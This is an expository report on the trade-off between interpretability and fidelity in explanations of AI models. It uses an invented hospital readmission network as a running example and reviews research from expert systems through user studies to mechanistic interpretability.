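# Interpretability and Fidelity of AI Explanations, and How the Purpose of an Explanation Decides Between Them

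## What it means to explain a model, and where the two properties come from

An explanation of an AI model is an account, meant for people, of how the model gets from its input to its output. Programmers were trying to give the users of medical programs such accounts in the 1970s, and the field that works on the problem today is called explainable AI. Models have become harder to explain as they have grown, and nobody can follow the computation of a large one by reading it. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a neural network that classifies images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture.

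People judge explanations mainly on two properties. An explanation has *interpretability* to the extent that a person can understand it, and *fidelity* to the extent that it describes the model accurately. An explanation can be high in one and low in the other.

In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) call the model that makes the predictions the *task model*. A developer who wants people to understand the task model can build an *intrinsically interpretable model*, which is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short decision tree. Alternatively, the developer can keep a model that people cannot read directly and produce a separate *post-hoc explanation* for it. Markus and colleagues point out that a deep decision tree may be harder to read than a compact neural network, so the type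 of model does not by itself determine whether people can read it.

### One model and three ways to explain it

Take an invented hospital that wants to know which patients are likely to be back within 30 days of discharge. It trains a small neural network on 40 facts about each patient (age, diagnoses, number of medicines, admissions in the past year and so on). The network has 100 internal units and computes a risk between 0 and 1:

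$$\text{risk} = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_{j=1}^{100} v_j \, h\big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{40} w_{ji} x_i\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_{40}$ are the facts about the patient, $h$ is a simple fixed nonlinear function, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $w_{ji}$ and $v_j$ and the offsets $b_j$ and $c$, 4,201 numbers in all.

The hospital could give its doctors the formula and those 4,201 numbers. That explanation would be entirely true, and a doctor with a calculator and enough time could use it to work out the exact risk for any patient. But no doctor would learn from it why the network flagged the woman in bed six.

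An analyst could write three rules instead. A patient with three or more admissions in the past year is high-risk; so is a patient who takes more than ten medicines and lives alone; everyone else is low-risk. A doctor can understand these rules in seconds. Suppose the analyst tests them on 1,000 past patients and finds that they match the network's output for 870. For the other 130, the rules are wrong about what the network outputs. Even for the 870, the network may have used different information to reach the same answer, perhaps kidney function, which tends to be worse in people who take many medicines.

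The hospital could instead give the patient's record and risk score to a language model and ask for a paragraph explaining the score. The doctor reads that an early return is likely because the patient's heart failure has worsened, her diuretic dose changed last week and she has little help at home. It sounds like an explanation from a good colleague. But the language model was given only the record and the score, and the network's score may have come mostly from her postcode. The paragraph could still be right about the network, but nothing in how the language model produced it ensures that it is.

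The paragraph does have *plausibility*, which means that people find it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations invite overtrust where the stakes are highest. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, also stress that plausibility and faithfulness need not go together. Their example is heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a prediction. When the highlighted region looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method went wrong. The model and the method can each work or fail, and the review marks only one of the four combinations as a case where a viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion.

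### The main forms of explanation

The three rules are a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that an analyst fits to imitate the task model and offers as an explanation of it. The analyst runs the task model on many inputs and trains the surrogate on the outputs, not on what later happened to the patients. Because the surrogate is also a model, anyone can run it on new cases and count how often it agrees with the task model.

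An *attribution* gives each input a score for its influence on the output. For one patient, the scores might be +0.22 for past admissions, +0.09 for medicines, −0.03 for age, and so on through all 40 inputs. One common method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players. The analyst treats the inputs as players, adds one input to a group of the others, measures how much the prediction changes, and averages over all possible groups. With 40 inputs, there are $2^{39}$ such groups for each input, about 550 billion, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

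A *rationale* lists the important inputs without scoring them, for example past admissions, medicines and living alone. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the output, for instance that the network would have rated this patient low-risk with one admission in the past year instead of three. Markus and colleagues think counterfactual explanations suit clinics because doctors already talk to patients that way.

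These forms of explanation leave out different things. A surrogate gives an output for every patient, but sometimes it differs from the network's. A doctor can learn from an attribution which inputs mattered, but not what the network would predict if two of them changed at once. A counterfactual can be exactly true, but it covers only one alternative.

Dembinsky and colleagues also count natural-language explanations as a separate type, but they exclude text that a program produces by filling a template with attribution scores ("the main factor was past admissions"). Such text adds nothing to the scores, so they recommend testing the attribution itself. The exclusion matters for the hospital's paragraph because a freely written paragraph has no underlying attribution to test. Their review covers 41 groups of automatic metrics, only two of which they found researchers had applied to natural-language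 explanations.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* explanation covers the whole model, and a *local* one covers a single prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast a scientist who wants to know the key features that govern galaxy formation with someone who wants to know why a bank rejected a particular loan application. Scope affects fidelity. The hospital's three rules have to fit every patient. LIME, a widely used local method, slightly alters one patient's data many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to those nearby cases only. A straight line can follow a curve closely near one point and miss it badly elsewhere, so a local explanation is usually more accurate for individual predictions. However, local explanations for two similar patients may be quite different.

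### From expert systems to neural networks

An early example of the two properties diverging comes from medicine. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) described the problem of explaining the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. One way to make such a program explain itself was to write English text in advance and attach it to each part of the code. But if a programmer later changed the code and forgot to update the text, the explanation would no longer match what the program did.

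The alternative was to translate the code into English, which kept the explanation consistent with the code but made it strange to read. A physician who asked how the program had checked thyroid function got a numbered list in which the program added myxedema (a thyroid condition) to one set of conditions, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Several of these steps were bookkeeping, and Swartout thought they were more likely to confuse a physician than to enlighten one. A physician would care that the program was about to lower the dose, but the list included this only as a hint.

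Swartout also wanted to explain the medical reason for lowering the dose. The code did not contain that reason, since a program can carry out the correct steps without any record of why they are correct. In his system, XPLAIN, an automatic programmer wrote the advisor from stated medical principles and recorded how each step followed from them, so that physicians could also ask for the justification.

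Ten years later, Moore and Paris (1991) listed nine requirements in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. They called the first one "fidelity" and argued that an explanation has to come from the same knowledge that the program uses to solve problems. Requirements further down the list concern the user. The explanation should be in natural language, answer follow-up questions, and take into account what the user already knows.

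All this assumed that people had written the knowledge down. Nobody had done so for neural networks, and in the 1990s researchers turned to extracting readable rules from trained networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed the methods. The online guide *Understanding the data* lists the survey's criteria for good rules as accuracy, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility and consistency.

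Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured both properties. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle. It generates inputs, has the network classify them, and grows a decision tree from the results, always expanding the branch where it can gain the most agreement with the network. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the facts, because a tree that copies the network's mistakes gains fidelity but loses accuracy. On a set of heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the tree 81.8%, and they agreed on 94.1%.

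Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 decision points to keep them comprehensible, and fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across their four data sets. They noted that in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network closely. They had no direct measure of comprehensibility, so they counted decision points and the symbols in them. The two counts could rank trees differently. On data about protein-coding DNA, one rival algorithm's trees averaged 66 decision points and another's averaged 155, but the trees with fewer decision points used about three times as many symbols.

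Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, described a trade-off of "interpretability versus fidelity" in rule and tree surrogates, and proposed to avoid it by showing users a similar past case from the training data. A past case is easy to understand however complex the model is. But even though the case really happened, it may not explain the model faithfully, because the network may not have relied on the resemblance that the user sees. They partly addressed this problem by probing the network around the query and choosing the case according to the inputs that mattered there, but the choice of case then depends on how faithful that local probe is.

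Gilpin and colleagues restated the two properties for deep learning as "interpretability" and "completeness". They observed that a perfectly complete explanation of a network always exists, since one can reveal every operation and parameter, as in the hospital's list of 4,201 numbers. The hard part is making it readable. They also cited Herman's warning that people rate simple explanations more highly, so developers who rely on such ratings may end up with persuasive systems rather than transparent ones. They considered it unethical to simplify a description to win trust if users cannot understand its limits.

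### A definition that asks for both

Markus and colleagues built on that account. They defined an AI system as explainable if its task model is intrinsically interpretable or if it comes with a post-hoc explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. In the first case the model is its own explanation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful. They also divided interpretability into clarity and parsimony, and fidelity into soundness and completeness.

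Both properties come in degrees, although the definition reads as a yes-or-no test. The hospital's list of weights plainly fails that test, and so does the paragraph until someone shows that it is true of the network. The three rules are harder to classify because they match the network on 87% of patients and the definition sets no threshold for faithfulness.

Some writers build the compromise into the terms themselves. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) asks only for "accuracy sufficiency", meaning enough accuracy for the user and the setting, and accepts that it might be worth giving up some accuracy for an explanation that people can follow. The vocabulary varies a good deal:

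| Source | Name for interpretability, or for parts of it | Name for fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and Paris | naturalness, sensitivity | fidelity |
| Craven and Shavlik | comprehensibility | fidelity |
| Gilpin and colleagues | interpretability | completeness |
| *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* | communicative effectiveness | accuracy sufficiency |
| Markus and colleagues | interpretability | fidelity |
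| Dembinsky and colleagues | parsimony, plausibility | fidelity, faithfulness |

"Completeness" causes the most confusion. Gilpin and colleagues use it for fidelity as a whole, and Markus and colleagues use it for one part of fidelity. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* treats it as separate from fidelity, so leaving out secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but no less faithful. This report follows Markus and colleagues in calling an explanation complete if it is enough to work out the model's output from its input. The last row of the table also obscures a disagreement about plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues place it on the interpretability side, but this report treats it separately because a doctor can understand an explanation without believing it.

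The hospital would like an explanation as true as the list of weights and as readable as the three rules, but it may not be able to have both in full. Markus and colleagues hold that which one to give up, and how much of it, should then depend on why the explanation is needed. The purpose may be to check the model for other faults, to justify a decision to other people, or to learn something new from the model.

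## Interpretability: whether a person can understand the explanation

A doctor can read the hospital's three rules in seconds and work out what they imply for the woman in bed six. Most people would call the rules interpretable for that reason, but researchers have found it hard to define interpretability. Markus and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attempted definition.

Some computer scientists call a system interpretable if someone can prove that its outputs relate correctly to its inputs. Such a proof may reassure an engineer, but it does little to help a doctor who cannot follow it. Other writers start from the user. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, but this definition does not specify what makes terms understandable.

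The third kind of definition, from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), treats interpretability as a latent property, meaning one that nobody can set or measure directly. A designer can change the number of features in a model or the layout of the screen, and a researcher can then measure whether people get better at predicting the model's output or noticing its mistakes. The design changes affect interpretability, which in turn affects how well people do these tasks, much as running more each week affects fitness, which in turn affects resting pulse.

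Markus and colleagues adopt this third approach and name two underlying factors, clarity and parsimony. An analyst can check both without consulting readers, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues insist on judging interpretability by how people behave. On their view, researchers have to test whether a clear and compact explanation helps anyone.

### Clarity and parsimony

An explanation has clarity if it gives a single rationale and gives similar rationales for similar cases. It has parsimony if its form is compact. The hospital's three rules have both clarity and parsimony.

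The analyst could instead have written two rules: patients with three or more admissions in the past year are high-risk, and patients under 50 are low-risk. This explanation is even shorter, but a 45-year-old with four admissions meets both rules, and a 60-year-old with one admission meets neither. Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose work Markus and colleagues draw on, measure this kind of ambiguity by how much the rules overlap and how much of the range of possible patients they cover.

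Local explanations can also be short but unclear when similar cases get different explanations. For example, two patients may have almost the same record and the same risk score, but a local method attributes one score to past admissions and the other to kidney function. Each explanation fits on one line, but a doctor who reads both will wonder what the network is doing. For attributions, researchers can test whether nearly identical cases with nearly identical outputs get nearly identical attribution scores. Markus and colleagues found no such metric for local surrogates.

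An explanation can also be clear but much too long. The analyst could write 300 rules in a fixed order and let the first one that applies decide. Every patient would then get exactly one answer for one reason. But no doctor on a ward round will read down to rule 212, and that rule makes sense only for patients who matched none of the 211 before it.

A shorter explanation is not always better. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine two models that both rate a long, mixed product review as positive. One model's explanation highlights the single word "nice", while the other's highlights a longer selection that summarizes the review. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the single word easier to understand but far less useful, since a reader learns nothing about how the model weighed the complaints.

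### Understanding, belief, satisfaction and trust

Interpretability is different from plausibility, though people often confuse them. Suppose the network really does rate patients from one postcode as high-risk, and the explanation is "lives in that postcode". A doctor will understand this but may refuse to believe it. Conversely, a patient may find a page of laboratory terms convincing because it came from a hospital, without understanding any of it.

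Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its fidelity to the model. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. The explanation might cite three earlier convictions when the score came mostly from the defendant's age. Because the explanation looks sensible, the judge would have no reason to question it, and the defendant's lawyer would dispute the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the error carries legal consequences. They also hold that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, not fidelity.

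In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg add that persuasion is one of the explainer's goals. The person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and can then judge whether the steps behind it were reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, especially when the model is wrong.

The same paper describes explanations that readers understand easily but wrongly. In some text classifiers, one component selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. A reader who sees the selected words assumes that their meaning drove the decision. But the selecting component could signal the answer by position, for instance by picking words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested three such systems by training a separate classifier that saw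 only which positions the system had selected. On news articles with four possible topics, this classifier scored between 35% and 42%, against 25% for guessing. The positions therefore carried some information about the topic, though this does not prove that the systems used it. An explanation that is easy to read is interpretable only if the reader also understands correctly what it conveys.

Satisfaction is easier to separate from understanding, because researchers can test the difference in an experiment. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best ages for invented individuals to start claiming US Social Security benefits. After each practice case, one group got an informative explanation, for example, that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. A second group got an empty explanation, for example,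 that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, and a third group got no explanation.

On the test cases, the informed group's answers were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for the group given empty explanations and 2.9 years for the group given none. The informed group's advantage over the group with empty explanations was statistically significant for both raw error and the bonus payments that participants earned, but its advantage over the group without explanations was significant only for the bonus payments. The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the system, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, which shows that satisfaction ratings can miss the difference between an informative explanation and an empty one. The experiment does not show that any explanation will please people, because empty explanations did not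 leave participants significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did.

People can trust a system without any explanation of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which people trust because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the systems in practice. Understanding a system also does not always change how much people trust it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in their experiments.

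In those experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also varied transparency, meaning whether people could see the model's internals. Markus and colleagues instead call a model transparent if people can understand it without further help. The hospital's list of 4,201 numbers makes the network fully transparent in the first sense, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. A company could also keep its network's weights secret and still give doctors three rules that they understand.

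### How researchers measure interpretability

The easiest measures to compute count the rules in an explanation, the levels of a decision tree, or the non-zero weights in a linear model. These counts are hard to compare across formats, since nobody knows how many weights equal one level of a tree. Friedler and colleagues proposed a common unit, the number of arithmetic and logical operations needed to run the model on one case. By that count, the hospital's network needs about 8,200 additions and multiplications per patient, while the three rules need at most three checks.

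Other measures involve people. In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the task model will output, whether or not that output is correct. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's output. When the output is a number, such as a price, researchers measure the gap between prediction and output instead. In *counterfactual simulation*, participants also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one.

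Forward simulation scores depend on an explanation's fidelity as well as its interpretability. A doctor who applied the three rules perfectly would match the network on only 87% of past patients, because the rules predict the network's output incorrectly for the rest. A low score may therefore mean that people misunderstood the explanation, or that they understood it correctly but it misdescribed the model. Comparing people's answers with what the explanation implies, as well as with the model's outputs, would distinguish the two cases.

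Researchers also record response time and error detection, which is whether people notice when the model is wrong. A doctor who needs four minutes to reach the right answer cannot use the explanation at the bedside. People often want explanations to help them catch errors, but they can do that without understanding the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to catch the errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

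Doshi-Velez and Kim sort all such tests into three levels according to how close they come to real use:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation has the intended users do the real task. The hospital would check whether its ward doctors catch more of the network's mistakes with the explanation than without it.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, such as students who predict the network's output for invented patients.
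- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people, only a proxy such as the number of rules.

Evidence from the real task is the strongest, but doctors' time is expensive. Proxies are cheap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model. Some researchers have recently tried to save money by replacing human readers with language models in simulation tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation, so a good score may reveal little about whether the explanation would help a person.

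### Easier to simulate, but no better decisions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether the usual proxies for interpretability are valid. In four online experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw the weights or saw a black box that hid them. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same price for almost all the apartments shown, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked.

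In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its output most accurately, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than even those who saw a black box. These two groups' average errors differed by $129,000, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

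People who saw the simple, visible model understood it better and said they were slightly more confident in it, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, nearly everyone would have done better to accept the model's price.

The models also made some large mistakes. They added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they priced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.5 million. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw a black box, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected that seeing the weights would help people spot the problem.

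A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model. Again they followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the black box, but seeing the weights did not make them worse at correcting mistakes. Pricing the apartments first may have made people look at them properly. Alternatively, people in the earlier experiments may have anchored on their own guess of the model's price, which was highest for those who could simulate the model best.

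The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step. Seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the mistakes, but the difference disappeared when people saw a message in red about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This suggests the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

The experiments covered only lay people, apartments and very small models, and did not record how participants reasoned. Still, they show that reproducing a model's output and judging it are different abilities, so a doctor who has learned a rule well can reproduce its mistakes too.

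### What later studies confirm and revise

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) casts doubt on measuring interpretability by an explanation's size. In the study, 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some participants learned from a decision tree two or three levels deep, some from a linear model with three or six non-zero weights, and some from a mixture. The experimenters chose cases on which the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so fidelity was the same for everyone.

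The difference in size had no significant effect, while the effect of format depended on the data. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's outputs, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. For wine, once the explanation was off the screen, people who had learned the weights predicted 72.3% correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned the tree. They were also better at changing a wine's attributes to flip the network's answer, but succeeded only 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people with the tree.

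This result does not quite contradict the apartment experiments, where eight visible weights were much harder to use than two. People choosing between two labels can often ignore the small weights, but naming a price requires the whole sum. Still, it does mean that a designer cannot assume a shallower tree or a shorter list of weights will be easier to use.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap explained the AI's decisions by marking a stretch of the curve. For 51 participants, it always marked the correct stretch, so the explanation was entirely true. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, these participants predicted 69% of the AI's decisions on average, where guessing would give 50%.

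The 51 participants' scores varied widely. Twenty-three got at least 16 of 20 right, while many of the others did little better than chance. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers could correctly describe what the AI was looking for. Nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, while others may have learned to use the heatmaps without learning how the AI decides.

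People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group whose heatmaps were least accurate, people predicted 52.5% of decisions, barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who were already doing well.

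The interface can greatly affect how well people understand an explanation. *SimXAI* (2026) reports on a layer added to TalkToModel, a system that lets people ask about a model's predictions in a chat. Over 30 sessions, the share of questions that users answered correctly rose from 53% to 84%, and the average chat shortened from 7.4 minutes to 5.8. The sample is small, but the result fits the view of interpretability as a latent property, since neither clarity nor parsimony covers how a chat system handles a question.

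### The same explanation for different readers

Suppose the network's developer and the woman in bed six both receive the attribution for her score: +0.22 for past admissions, +0.14 for postcode, +0.09 for medicines, and smaller numbers for the other 37 inputs. The developer knows that these numbers are contributions to a risk between 0 and 1, sees that postcode should not count for so much, and checks the training data. The patient does not know what 0.22 is part of, whether it is a lot, or whether she can do anything about it. She might reasonably take the number for past admissions to mean that going to hospital made her ill.

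Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this difference in terms of *cognitive chunks*, the units into which people group information. A clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, where someone else sees two unrelated words. A list of forty inputs might be six or seven chunks to a heart specialist but forty to the patient, who would find it much harder to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms things they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A scientist can also spend days on an explanation that would take too long to use at a bedside.

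Markus and colleagues accept that their definitions depend on the user. For instance, they count an attribution as parsimonious only if people can understand its features. But the counts they collect for measuring parsimony don't depend on the user, so an explanation would get the same score whether it was meant for a developer or a patient. A claim that an explanation is interpretable is therefore incomplete without the intended user, the task and the time available. Even a test on people can mislead if it excludes some of them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, so their results describe only readers who could already follow the format.

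Designers also cannot assume that experts will read an explanation correctly. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, data scientists using two popular interpretability tools trusted the tools too much and misused them.

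## Fidelity: whether the explanation is true of the model

A doctor can fully understand an explanation and still get a false idea of the network if the explanation misdescribes it. Markus and colleagues divide fidelity into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if what it states about the task model is true, and complete if it is enough to work out the model's output from any input.

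### Soundness and completeness

The terms "soundness" and "completeness" come from formal logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it can prove all of them. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues applied both terms to explanations in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), describing soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth".

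The list of 4,201 weights is both sound and complete. The statement "The network would have rated this patient low-risk with one admission instead of three" may be exactly true, which makes it sound, but it is very incomplete because a doctor cannot use it to work out the next patient's score. The hospital's three rules are closer to complete than to sound, because they give an answer for every patient but disagree with the network on 130 patients in 1,000.

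Rules that give 130 wrong answers arguably fail on completeness too, because they don't let anyone reliably work out the network's output. Dembinsky and colleagues find correctness and completeness similarly hard to separate in heatmaps. A heatmap that marks only one of several features the model used is correct but incomplete, and one that marks all of them along with some irrelevant ones is complete but partly incorrect. They think that both heatmaps misrepresent the model and that evaluators cannot measure the two faults separately, so they treat fidelity as a single property. That is reasonable for heatmaps, since viewers assume that an unmarked region did not matter. It is less convincing for counterfactuals, because readers don't expect a counterfactual to describe the whole network.

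Designers can vary soundness and completeness separately, as Kulesza and colleagues did with a music recommender. It picked artists by looking at 15 listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs with a set of 100 decision trees. A sound but less complete explanation showed some of the real trees but only five of the listeners, and left out how the parts fitted together. A complete but less sound one showed all 15 listeners and the whole process, but replaced the trees with a single test of one feature. A third was high in both, and people who received it earned three of the four best scores for understanding the recommender. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness helped more than soundness, though only 17 people took part, spread over four versions.

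An explanation can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg show this with text classifiers in which one component selects words from the text and a second classifies the text from those words. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component receives nothing else. Suppose a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but complains that it is too short. The first component could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", based only on a prejudice in its training data, and pass on only the word "disappointed". The highlighted word would then accurately show what the second component used, but not that the first component had already made the decision.

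### Accuracy, truth about the world and expert opinion

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer. If a network flags a healthy woman because of her postcode, a faithful explanation gives the postcode as the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of fidelity to work as well on a model's mistakes as on its successes, and they reject tests that compare an explanation with a reference answer written by people, since such answers show how people think the model should decide.

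A good argument for the model's answer also may not describe how the model reached it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes the two. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether it is raining in a photograph. "People are holding umbrellas" is good evidence of rain, but the model may have relied on the grey sky, or on the fact that most questions about rain in its training data had the answer "yes".

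Scientists often explain a model because they want to learn about the thing it predicts, and for that purpose even perfect fidelity is not enough. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain of approximations:

$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$$

Here $f$ is the real phenomenon, $h$ is a model trained to predict it, and $g$ is an explanation of the model. A scientist checks reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and checks fidelity by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check shows whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. The hospital's network might predict returns very well from the number of medicines, and an explanation might describe this with complete accuracy. It would not follow that taking patients off their medicines keeps them out of hospital,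 since sicker people take more of them.

Oh and Jin accept that a good enough record justifies belief in a model's predictions without any account of how the model works, but they don't accept this for claims about mechanism. In their view, a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from established theory, independent evidence or an experiment. The same holds for explanations that trace a network's internal circuits, because they also describe only the network.

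### Two heatmaps that fool the viewer

Agreement with experts is an even less reliable guide. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a hypothetical classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the scan. If a heatmap highlights this background, a radiologist who compares it with the outline of the tumour will give it a very low mark. But the heatmap is faithful, and it reveals a serious flaw, because the classifier would probably fail at any hospital that labels its scans differently.

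Lago and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess plausibility and fidelity independently, but they also recommend testing plausibility first and checking fidelity only for explanation methods that pass. An evaluator who followed that order with this classifier could reject the explanation method because it exposed the classifier's fault. The order makes sense only if someone has already established that the model relies on the right parts of the input.

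The heatmap that Jacovi and Goldberg invented has the opposite fault. It marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Suppose the model sorts 100 reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 80 right, but a user who learns to reverse the answer whenever the heatmap marks punctuation gets all 100. Yet each heatmap misrepresents which words drove the decision. A light that turned green for right answers and red for wrong ones would help the user just as much without explaining the model's decisions.

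No real method would detect the model's errors so exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but they point out that any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results. Better results therefore do not establish fidelity. Neither does human approval, because people who need the explanation do not already know how the model reasoned and so cannot check whether the explanation is true.

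Forward simulation seems closer to a test of fidelity, since its score doesn't depend on the right answer. But the invented heatmap passes this test too. Someone who sees a positive review with its punctuation highlighted will correctly predict that the model's output was "negative". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that is harder to fool. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction, while random words from the first text would be little help.

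### The same output by a different route

Even this better test compares only outputs, and two models can produce the same output in different ways. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of sorting in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). One program might sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and another by splitting the list, sorting each half and merging them. Both return the same list, so a description of the first program predicts every output of the second but misdescribes how it works.

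Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement in outputs *behavioural faithfulness* and agreement in the steps between input and output *explanatory faithfulness*. Explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation detailed enough to run as a program. The explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the intermediate values $s_i$ it gives for each layer $i$ closely match the network's own values $x_i$, for inputs of the kind in question.

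An explanation can match a model's outputs in every test and still be wrong about the model in two ways. First, it might give different outputs on cases that weren't tested. The analyst's rule about medicines might match the network on all 1,000 past patients even though the network uses kidney function. The two would disagree about a young patient with failing kidneys and only two medicines, so a wider set of test patients could expose the error. Second, the explanation might describe different steps from the ones the model uses, as with the sorting programs, where no set of test lists would reveal the difference. That difference matters to an engineer who plans to change one step of the program, but not to someone who only wants to know what the output will be.

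Olah shows how an explanation can go wrong inside a very small network. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Olah then trained a *transcoder* as a substitute for the layer. A transcoder learns to give the same output as the layer while keeping few of its own units active, which makes it easier to read. With ordinary random inputs, the transcoder learned almost the same units as the original layer. But when one particular input, three ones followed by zeros, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit that responded to that input and produced the whole answer. That kept fewer units active, because one unit could do the work of three. The output was still right, but the original layer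 handles each number separately and has no unit for that input, so a researcher who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorized it.

Olah removed this false memory by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in each input, though some of the other units were slightly distorted. He describes the work as preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related fault in a substitute for another toy model whose true workings were known. The substitute matched the model's behaviour but represented several successive steps as a sum of single steps.

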